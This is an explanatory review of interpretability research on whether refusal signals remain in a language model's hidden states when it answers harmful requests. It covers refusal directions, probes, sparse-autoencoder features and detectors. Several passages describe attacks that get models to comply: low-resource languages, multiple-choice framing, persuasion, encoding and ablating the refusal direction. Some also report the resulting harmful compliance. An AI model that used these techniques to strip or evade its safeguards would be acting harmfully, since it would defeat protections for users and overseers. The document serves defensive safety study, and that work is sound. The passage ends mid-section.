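# Do refusal signals persist in a language model's hidden states when it complies with a harmful request?

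## What would it mean for a refusal to persist without being spoken?

Chat assistants run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting one piece at a time. Developers use safety training to teach these models to decline harmful requests, typically with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". But disguised wording, an unusual question format, a less common language or further training can each lead a model to answer a kind of request it normally refuses. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while producing such an answer. Several groups report that these numbers still contain signs of harm or of refusal.

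Requests in less common languages give a clear example. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in languages that are plentiful on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in scarce ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 4.4% of the harmful prompts in Amharic. The researchers then used only the plentiful languages to construct a score from the models' internal activations. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier built on that score can therefore flag a harmful request that the model answers.

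From the model's output alone, this failure looks the same as one in which nothing in the model represents the harm. The classifier's flag means "harmful", so it doesn't show that the model was still refusing internally.

### Hidden states

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (usually) several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers; Llama-3-8B, a model common in this research, has 32. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network called an MLP processes the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector:

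h(next layer) = h + attention output + MLP output

The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, or activation. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

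Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a *chat template*, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The tokens that open the assistant's turn are called the assistant header. Many researchers measure the model's hidden states at these tokens because the model has processed the whole request by then but hasn't started its answer.

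Safety training uses sample refusals or ratings of better and worse answers to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that govern every layer and stay fixed after training. It adds no separate refusal module, so its effects must appear in how hidden states differ from one request to the next.

### Direction, projection, ablation

The simplest way to find such a difference is to subtract averages. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, take the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time, and compute

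r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This *difference-in-means* vector points from the harmless cluster towards the harmful one. Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, the same direction with length one. The *projection* r̂·h (multiply matching entries, then add up) measures how far a hidden state h lies along that direction. *Steering* adds some multiple of r to h. *Ablation* removes the component along r̂ altogether:

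h' = h − r̂(r̂·h)

After ablation the projection is exactly zero, and everything at right angles to r̂ is as it was.

In an invented three-dimensional example, two harmful prompts have hidden states (4, 5, 2) and (4, 3, 0), with mean (4, 4, 1), and two harmless prompts have hidden states (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), with mean (1, 0, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose that the later layers produce a refusal whenever a hidden state's projection onto r̂ reaches 4.5. Suppose also that a harmful prompt in a rare language has hidden state (3, 2, 3).

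| Prompt | Hidden state | Projection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 5, 2) | 6.4 | refusal |
| Harmful B | (4, 3, 0) | 4.8 | refusal |
| Harmless A | (2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | answer |
| Harmless B | (0, 0, 1) | 0.0 | answer |
| Harmful, rare language | (3, 2, 3) | 3.4 | answer |

The rare-language prompt projects to a value between the two group averages, 5.6 and 0.6. A classifier with its cut-off halfway between them, at 3.1, flags the prompt as harmful, but the model still answers because the value is below the refusal threshold of 4.5. This involves no internal conflict, because flagging and refusal have different cut-offs on the same line.

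Ablation changes Harmful A from (4, 5, 2) to (0.16, −0.12, 2), which has a projection of zero, and the model answers it. Steering adds to the projection instead. Adding a quarter of r raises the rare-language prompt's projection from 3.4 to 4.65, and the model refuses. But adding all of r raises Harmless B's projection from 0 to 5, and the model refuses that too. A refusal that returns under steering is therefore informative only if the dose is well below what a harmless prompt would need. Aziz and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower projections than their counterparts in high-resource languages, and needed a larger addition before refusals peaked.

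Real hidden states have far more dimensions, and researchers often report the cosine, which is the projection divided by the length of h. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Llama-3.1-8B, using a direction computed from refused and non-refused prompts. Benign prompts had a cosine of about 0.03 and a harmful reference set about 0.34. Questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model refused in most of ten attempts had a cosine of only 0.11 to 0.12, so you can't tell from an intermediate cosine alone whether the model refused or answered. When the researchers posed the same questions as multiple choice, the cosine dropped to between 0.035 and 0.038 and the model picked a letter. In this model, then, it complied with almost no refusal signal, but the same comparison in Qwen3-8B was weak and noisy.

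### The 2024 experiments on refusal

Much of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate r at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Using another 32 instructions of each kind, they kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing little else. A vector is called a *refusal direction* because of this effect on behaviour, since an average difference between harmful and harmless prompts might reflect topic or tone instead.

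To test whether the direction was necessary, they ablated it at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these; now refusal rates fell and unsafe answers appeared. To test sufficiency, they added r at a single layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers scored refusals by looking for stock phrases, and had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether each answer was harmful. Removing the direction left scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics almost unchanged in most of the models, so the loss of refusals was not a side effect of breaking the model. (Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, did drop consistently.)

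These tests support the causal word "mediates" by showing that, in these models, refusal comes and goes with one component of the hidden state. The word doesn't imply anything about what that component represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", and describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract the direction. Aziz and colleagues use the same subtraction and call the result a harmfulness direction, although removing it from Qwen2.5-7B cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero. The two names may not be interchangeable, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that models hold harm and refusal along different directions.

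The word "single" has also needed qualifying. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed, with typical pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way. Ablating the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on incomplete or unsupported requests. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that ablation increases harmful compliance less reliably in models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

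A component that mediates refusal may not stay present when the model complies. Arditi and colleagues checked one such case, using an adversarial string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The component fell to about its level on harmless prompts.

### Four claims

A statement that refusal "persists" in a complying model can mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that harm is *decodable*, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can tell harmful requests from harmless ones even where the model answers both. The probe should be tested on prompts that were not in its training data, preferably in a different style, because Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for malicious inputs generalise poorly. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested a probe on models that skip some layers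 to save computation. By layer 16, it scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were classified as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

Decoding a refusal signal from a model's hidden states is, on its own, little evidence about how the model tends to behave. A probe can also use hidden states to distinguish French from German, but that doesn't imply the model has a suppressed tendency to refuse requests in French.

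A refusal signal is *active* when the component known to cause refusals is present although the output complies. To show this, researchers need to confirm through an ablation or steering test that the component drives refusal in the model concerned, then compare its size in complying runs with its size in both refused and harmless ones. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report such a signal for some adversarial prompts in *HARC*. The refusal component is strong at the tokens of the harmful answer, which they argue is too late to change the answer's course. The signal is not active for the multiple-choice questions of Epifantsev and colleagues.

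Refusal is *recoverable* if a small intervention on the complying model brings it back. Controls are important here because a large enough push makes a model refuse anything. To control for this, Aziz and colleagues added their direction to prompts that a classifier flagged as harmful and removed it from the rest, after calibrating the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Refusal of harmful prompts in those languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The intervention was fairly selective but incomplete, since about two thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B still answered had received the push. Li and Harris instead switched a single later layer on or off. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal, and skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers; another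 170 refusals did not change.

Recovering a refusal, even cleanly, does not establish where it came from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) points out that models without safety training also look safe once their answer opens with a refusal phrase, because continuing a refusal is an ordinary pattern of language. An intervention that supplies the start of a refusal may therefore produce the rest of it, even if the model's hidden states held no refusal signal beforehand.

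The strongest claim is that safety training left a standing disposition to refuse, a *latent safety prior*, which is suppressed rather than absent when the model complies. To support it, researchers would have to compare the model with its version before safety training and find the signal in more than one kind of failure. They would also want to see refusal return when they remove whatever suppresses it, without adding any refusal from outside. Epifantsev and colleagues ran this last kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. They disabled ten attention heads (parts of the attention step) that drive the choice of an answer letter. The probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Suppression predicts such a rise, but this one is small, and the model still gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.65.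 The result also shows that the stronger of the four claims do not always imply the weaker ones, since refusal was faintly recoverable here although its usual signal was close to the benign level.

Decoding harmfulness from a model's hidden states does not establish that the model has a latent safety prior. Even without safety training, a model's training data presumably includes enough about poisons and fraud for it to represent them differently from cake recipes, and a probe could detect that difference even if the model had no disposition to refuse. A latent safety prior also requires that the signal play a causal role, be strong enough to matter, and originate in safety training, and probe accuracy is not evidence for any of these.

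The literature has no settled vocabulary for this. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) write of "innate safety" and "alignment priors", and hold that "the safety prior persists in hidden states even when not directly verbalized". In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues use the term "recognition–enforcement gap". This sounds like a claim about mechanism, but they note that their probes do not show that the model uses the probed features when it generates text. "Latent safety prior" refers here only to the strongest claim, whatever term a given author uses.

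## Does a model separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse?

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by comparing a model's average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. A well-behaved model refuses the first group and answers the second, so the difference mixes the harm in the request with the refusal that follows. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. In chat versions of Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, hidden states at the end of the user's instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the chat template reflected whether the model would refuse it.

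### Two token positions

The first position is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template (in Llama2, to the tag that closes the instruction). Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so these are the first and last positions before the answer where a hidden state can reflect the complete request. The template tokens are the same for every request, so if two requests produce different hidden states at the last template token, the difference must come from the instruction through attention.

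The researchers had noticed that chat models refuse significantly fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. If the refusal were already determined by the end of the instruction, removing those tokens should make little difference. The drop suggests that, in some cases at least, the refusal forms while the model processes the template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that safety mechanisms tend to be anchored in the template region. In their account, information about the request, such as its harmfulness, collects there, and the model relies too heavily on that information when it starts its answer.

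A plausible reason is that safety training places the same few tokens between almost every request and its answer, so training could easily link refusal to those tokens. But a prompt without them also looks unlike the conversations in chat training, so the model may just behave less like a chat assistant. The observation justifies comparing the two positions, but it doesn't show what either encodes.

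### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used the hidden states of the two groups that show the intended behaviour, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, as reference clusters. They then tested which cluster the accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones lay closer to. An accepted harmful request shares its harmfulness with the first cluster and its outcome with the second, so the closer cluster indicates whether the hidden state at a given token position encodes harmfulness or refusal.

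The comparison gives a score for each hidden state h:

score(h) = similarity to refused-harmful cluster − similarity to accepted-harmless cluster

A positive score means h lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The researchers interpret the score at the last instruction token as the model's "belief" about harmfulness and the score at the last template token as its "belief" about refusal, though each score measures only the position of h relative to two clusters.

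To take invented numbers, suppose an accepted harmful request has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to the two clusters at the last instruction token, and 0.4 and 0.8 at the last template token. Its harmfulness score is then 0.2 and its refusal score is −0.4. The real test cases followed this pattern:

| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
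|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The researchers repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens. Only the last instruction token sorted both test groups by harmfulness in every model.

The finding depends on a single token, and hidden states differ a good deal between, say, a full stop and a noun. If harmful examples end in one of these more often than harmless ones do, subtracting averages will pick up that difference. Clusters at the last instruction token are therefore not enough on their own to show that the model represents harm there.

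The clusters at the last template token are ambiguous in a different way, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The clusters might follow the model's own assessment of harmfulness. The model may answer some harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless, and refuse some harmless ones because it misjudges them as harmful, which would produce the same table. Zhao and colleagues had to intervene on the hidden states to rule this out.

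### The reply-inversion experiment

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token, each as a difference between cluster averages. They report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama2. Ablating the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction would therefore leave √(1 − 0.1²), or about 99.5%, of its length. A low cosine is weak evidence on its own that the model separates harmfulness from refusal, because the two directions come from different tokens and a model might represent a single concept along different directions at different tokens.

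Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that, in all three models, adding either direction while the model processes a harmless instruction makes it refuse. The harmfulness direction might cause refusal indirectly, by making the model treat the request as harmful, while the refusal direction might produce refusal words directly.

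The researchers therefore devised a task in which the two routes should lead to different words. They described what the user wanted, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, because a harmful request now calls for a word that often opens a compliant answer, and a harmless request calls for one that sounds like a refusal. A direction that makes the model treat the request as more harmful should push the answer towards "Certainly", while a direction that only promotes refusal words should push it towards "No".

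Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed both answers as a change in assessed harm would. The cake request gives the stronger evidence because this direction produces refusals in ordinary chat, yet here it moved the model away from "No", the refusal-like word. A direction that only promoted refusal words would have left "No" in place. A direction that merely registered the final punctuation mark also seems unlikely to change an answer about harm, so this result partly addresses the concern about the last token.

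The evidence on the refusal direction is less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues infer that the direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm, because steering with it leaves the answer about the cake unchanged. But the model also answers "No" without steering, and it would keep that answer if the direction slightly raised the assessed harm while pushing the model much harder towards the word "No".

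The bomb request is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally denies that a bomb could cause harm. That would be a strange effect for a direction that makes models refuse requests for cake recipes, so the direction more likely promotes "No" whatever the question. If so, the answer no longer reflects the model's assessment of harm, and the experiment can't show that the assessment stayed the same, which makes the result for the harmfulness direction firmer than this one.

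### Is answering "No" a refusal?

When the researchers summarised the work on a forum, a commenter asked what their "refusal rate" measured. In the ordinary steering experiment, it was the share of replies that contained stock phrases such as "Sorry", but in the inversion task it seemed to be the share of replies that were "No". Answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. The commenter argued that if steering with the refusal direction mostly produced "No", the direction had failed to produce a real refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that it mediates refusal at all. The commenter accepted that the result for the harmfulness direction still stood.

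The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, because the prompt offered the model only two words. They called "refusal direction" a functional description, meaning that steering with it makes a model decline in some contexts and produce other words that express refusal in others. They granted that this may be shallower than what the commenter meant by a true refusal. They hypothesise that fine-tuning teaches a model to use certain tokens in response to certain prompts, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce those tokens. They left open whether models have any higher-level concept of declining to answer. They said that without the two-word restriction, the model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers something like "No".

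The concession matters for any claim that refusal persists inside a complying model. If the refusal direction mainly promotes refusal words, finding it active would show that words like "Sorry" had become more likely, but not that the model had decided against helping.

A patching experiment suggests that the hidden state of a prompt's last token can carry somewhat more than a single word. Li and Harris ran a model on a benign request, replaced the final prompt token's hidden state at layer 16 with one from a harmful request, and changed nothing else. This altered the refusal framing of the response, but the response was still about the benign task. A tendency to refuse can therefore move between prompts without the topic of the harmful request. The transferred state may have contained both a harm signal and a refusal signal, so the experiment doesn't show which of them had the effect.

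### Fine-tuned models and a detector

Zhao and colleagues also tested models after fine-tuning had taught them to accept harmful instructions. According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuning had minimal effect on the models' internal belief of harmfulness. This is what you would expect if recognition and refusal are separate and the training acts mainly on refusal. (In the forum summary, the models view the harmful instructions as "harmless" after fine-tuning, but this appears to be a slip, since it contradicts both the abstract and the sentence before it in the summary.)

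On the project page, the researchers go further and describe the model's beliefs about both harmfulness and refusal as little changed by fine-tuning. The claim about refusal fits poorly with the clustering result, which suggested that hidden states at the last template token follow what the model does. If fine-tuning reverses what the model does but hardly changes the refusal score, then the score no longer tracks behaviour in fine-tuned models. It could reflect a refusal signal that later computation overrides or a leftover with no influence on the answer, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

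The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. They suggest this might help explain why fine-tuning a model on unsafe content in one category can make it unsafe in others. Training that weakens a shared refusal signal would affect every category, even if each category's harm signal did not change.

Disguised requests had negative refusal scores overall, meaning that their hidden states at the last template token resembled those of accepted requests. Their harmfulness scores stayed high for some types of disguise but not all.

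A detector can use the harm signal where it stays high. Zhao and colleagues built one, *Latent Guard*, which classifies a request by the cluster that its hidden state falls into. It needs no second language model, because the chat model computes these hidden states anyway. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to flag unsafe text, on requests that the chat models had failed to refuse. For requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The two were closer on requests that used other techniques.

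All of the persuasion prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged every request would have scored 100% on them. The researchers therefore also tested harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, where such a detector would score zero, and Latent Guard did particularly well on these too. The persuasion result is good evidence that harm can be decoded when a model fails to refuse. However, Latent Guard classified a quarter of the persuasion prompts as harmless, and for those the test provides no evidence that the model recognised the harm.

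### How separate are the two signals?

Whether a model separates recognising harm from deciding to refuse depends on the layer. *HARC* found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge only in the late layers. At middle depth, one researcher's "harmfulness direction" and another's "refusal direction" may therefore be nearly the same vector. *HARC* also found that some disguised requests suppress both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

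Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, applied the two-position method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using conversations that approach a harmful goal over several turns. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from benign ones as they went on. As a stand-in for refusal, they used the difference between successful and failed attempts, measured at the end-of-turn token. This outcome direction aligned only weakly with the harmfulness directions. The weak alignment is modest evidence that the models separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse, because the outcome direction also varied more across models, and a noisy direction tends to have a low cosine with any other direction. The study included no causal tests.

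Refusal could still depend on harm even if the two directions were cleanly separated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) proposes that the refusal decision uses only the part of a model's moral representations concerned with harm, not the broader representations involved in understanding moral questions. The researchers tested this causally in one model. In all four architectures they examined, the hidden states at the template's control tokens, where they locate the decision, vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At these tokens in OLMo, an open model, they detected no link between the direction for deciding to refuse and the direction for making a moral judgement. The cosine was at most 0.10, but unrelated directions would stay below 0.41 in 95% of cases, so the test could easily have missed a modest link.

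Recognition and refusal also respond differently to training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The researchers measured "refusal writing", which is how much the vector an MLP adds to the residual stream pushes the model towards refusing. Post-training increased refusal writing for harmful inputs relative to benign ones in all 18 pairs, and the median share of this effect from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Probes did not become systematically better at detecting harm over the same training. The researchers describe safety alignment as a pathway from recognition to writing, and post-training mainly changed the writing step.

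The link between recognising harm and refusing can also change without any training. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary conversation with settings in which a model can use software tools. The models retained substantial information about harmfulness in both, but with tools their refusals were easier to disrupt and followed a different decision threshold, a change that can by itself turn a refusal into an answer. Much of the difference appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it.

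### Recognition without refusal

A fall in the refusal rate could therefore come from either of two faults, and the rate alone can't show which. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes both in a study of requests written in encoded form. The encoding might damage the model's representation of harm, in which case the remedy is more or better safety data. Or it might leave that representation intact and disrupt only its use, in which case the link between recognition and refusal needs repair. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with a probe trained on other prompts, but withdrew the attempt because the probe did not meet their standard of evidence.

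In the accepted harmful requests that Zhao and colleagues studied, the model seems to recognise harm without deciding to refuse. The hidden states resemble those of refused harmful requests at the last instruction token, but resemble those of accepted harmless requests by the last template token. Harm can be decoded from these states, but there is little sign of an active refusal before the answer begins. When a probe flags a harmful request that the model goes on to answer, it may therefore be detecting recognition of harm rather than a persisting refusal signal.

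## How are unspoken refusal signals detected?

Researchers look for unspoken refusals by reducing a hidden state to a single number and comparing it with a cut-off. They can project the state onto a fixed direction, train a probe, compare the state with a list of refusal words, or check which features of a sparse autoencoder are active. The number's meaning depends more on the examples used to develop the measure, and on the layer and token measured, than on the formula.

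### Projections and trained probes

The simplest detector is r̂·h, the projection of the hidden state h onto a difference in means. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts of each kind to compute each direction. But a difference in means ignores how much each group varies. Suppose one entry of the hidden state differs by 3 on average between refused and answered requests but varies by 10 or more within each group, while another differs by 1 and hardly varies within each group. The difference in means points mostly along the first entry, although the second separates the groups almost perfectly.

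A logistic probe can learn to rely on the second entry. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is near 1 for examples that carry the label and near 0 for the rest. Only movement along w changes the score (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The probe's weights can point in a considerably different direction from the difference in means. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B declined with ones it answered wrongly, and found the two directions were 63° apart, a cosine of 0.45.

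A small neural network can also pick up patterns that no single direction captures. With one hidden layer, it computes

p = σ(v·g(Wh + c) + b)

where W, v, c and b are learned and g is a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative entries to zero. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a system called SafeSwitch from two such probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies them:

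P(harmful answer) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

SafeSwitch multiplies the two estimates and, if the product exceeds 0.5, turns on extra output weights that favour refusal. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, so the model answers as usual, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, so the extra weights are turned on. This cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered on one benchmark from 58% to 7%, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

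SafeSwitch flags a request only if the compliance estimate is high, so a flag suggests that the model has detected harm but is about to comply. The refusal that follows comes from weights that Han and colleagues trained on refusals written by GPT-4, so it isn't evidence that the original model had a hidden refusal.

### Comparison with refusal words

After the last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, apply the same matrix at every earlier layer too, to see which words the state favours at that depth. They studied models that accept images as well as text. Their detector needs no trained classifier:

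1. Collect words that the model often uses when it refuses harmful requests, such as "sorry".
2. Apply U to hidden states at the last prompt token, look at the five highest-scoring tokens in each layer, and add any that relate to refusal. Repeat until few new ones appear.
3. Make a vector v with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the collected words and 0 for all others.
4. For a new prompt, compute F = cos(Uh, v) at each layer.
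5. Add up F over the most informative layers (strictly, take the area under its curve) and flag the prompt if the total exceeds a cut-off.

To find the informative layers, the researchers average F separately over a few unsafe prompts and a few safe ones. They keep the range of layers where the gap between the averages is larger than in the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these are layers 16 to 29.

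HiddenDetect's published list of 20 tokens includes "illegal", "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy" as well as "sorry" and "unfortunately", so a high score may mean that the model is representing a dangerous topic rather than refusal. The tests don't settle this, because they measured whether HiddenDetect could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, not whether it could predict refusals. Averaged over four test sets, its AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) was 0.92 for LLaVA and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. The highest AUC for LLaVA, 0.997, came from a test whose harmful and harmless examples had different sources. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the AUC was 0.87.

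Jiang and colleagues also found that F was lower and peaked later for indirectly worded requests than for direct versions of the same requests. Images delayed the peak further, and attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. These results are consistent with a weakened refusal signal, but also with slower recognition of what the request is about.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a *feature*. A feature fires on a prompt when its weight is above zero, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that makes it fire.

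Joad and colleagues use a score to select features associated with refusal. For feature j, they compute

Δ(j) = f(j, refused harmful) − f(j, answered benign)

where f is the share of prompts in a group on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 45 of 50 refused harmful prompts and 5 of 50 answered benign ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Like a difference in means, this score mixes harm with refusal, so a feature for explosives could score as well as a feature for declining. Intervention helps here. Adding the ten best features to the hidden state raised refusals, while adding ten random features had a much weaker effect.

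Joad and colleagues report 11 refusal directions because they chose 11 categories, so the model may contain more or fewer. The differences between these directions are too large to be sampling noise. Fresh samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines above 0.95, while cosines between categories in Gemma-2-9B ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions also encode the reason for refusing. When the researchers added the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma refused harmful requests mostly by treating them as unclear.

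The features overlap much more than the directions do. The researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of 16,384 features for each category and report that all 11 lists share 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer. That count must be too high, because in their own comparisons some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787. The number shared by all 11 is still large, but such long lists may include many features that barely separate the groups, and ten of the categories used the same pool of benign prompts.

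A single feature or direction can be misleading when read on its own. One feature seems to represent missing attachments when the researchers look at all their data, but malware and doxxing when they look only at prompts about crime. The researchers also computed two refusal directions for Gemma, each from 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts in the same safety dataset. They selected prompts for the first direction by Gemma's own behaviour and for the second by the refusal labels supplied with the dataset. Removing the first direction reversed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the second reversed 75.8%. Yet adding the first made Gemma refuse everything. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal even if the model does not normally depend on it, and a low reading along that direction would not show that refusal is absent.

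For detection alone, sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A logistic probe on the full hidden state was nearly perfect, even when the prompts were disguised in unfamiliar ways. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data, and one on about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) likewise found that feature-based probes did worse than logistic regression on average across 113 datasets on many subjects.

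Features are more useful for tracing how a refusal arises. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies small sets of features that have a strong causal effect on refusal. It also finds that features for harmful concepts act upstream of those for refusal. The search started from features close to a known refusal direction, so it could have missed others.

### The label decides what a probe detects

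Suppose someone asks for a phishing email, and the model apologises, says it shouldn't help, and then writes the email. A researcher could label this example "harmful" based on the prompt type, or "complied" based on the model's response. A researcher who labels the text as the model writes it would mark the first few words "refusal" and the rest "harmful". Probes trained on these three kinds of labels could give different readings, each correct by its own labels.

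A prompt-type label marks whether the request is harmful. Smith and colleagues keep the label "harmful" even when a disguised request gets the model to answer. They also label a prompt harmless if its only task is counting the words in a harmful text. Their probe can show that harmfulness is decodable while a model complies, but it isn't trained to distinguish refusing from answering.

A probe trained on response labels predicts whether the model will refuse. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a logistic probe trained on 5,234 responses, of which 2,728 were refusals. It was right 89% of the time on test data, compared with about 52% for always guessing "refusal". But the prompts ranged from ordinary chat to disguised harmful requests, so the probe could get many cases right by recognising harm.

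*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a model on 70 harmful prompts, starting every answer with the same words. The model refused 41 and complied with 29. A logistic probe separated the two outcomes with an AUC of 0.85, although this figure is noisy because the sample is small. Since every prompt was harmful, the probe could not have relied on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

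The choice of groups also changes the direction itself. Joad and colleagues compared directions computed from different pairs of groups:

| Groups compared | Average cosine with "refused harmful − answered benign" |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | 0.47 |
| Refused benign − answered benign | 0.10 |

The second cosine is very low, which suggests that much of the usual direction reflects harm, or that models refuse benign requests differently from harmful ones. If the direction captured refusal alone, both cosines should be high.

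A label based on the text being written records what kind of answer the model is giving. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu averaged hidden states over the first eight tokens of each answer from Llama-3.2-1B and measured their distance from earlier examples of refusal and harmful compliance. The AUC was 0.96, but the model has usually written "I can't" or something similar by the eighth token, so the detector may be recognising a refusal that is already written. The test set contained only 14 compliant answers and 226 refusals. The reported scores imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 compliant answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals as compliant. Its accuracy was 88%, lower than the 94% it would have reached by calling every answer a refusal.

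### Layer and token

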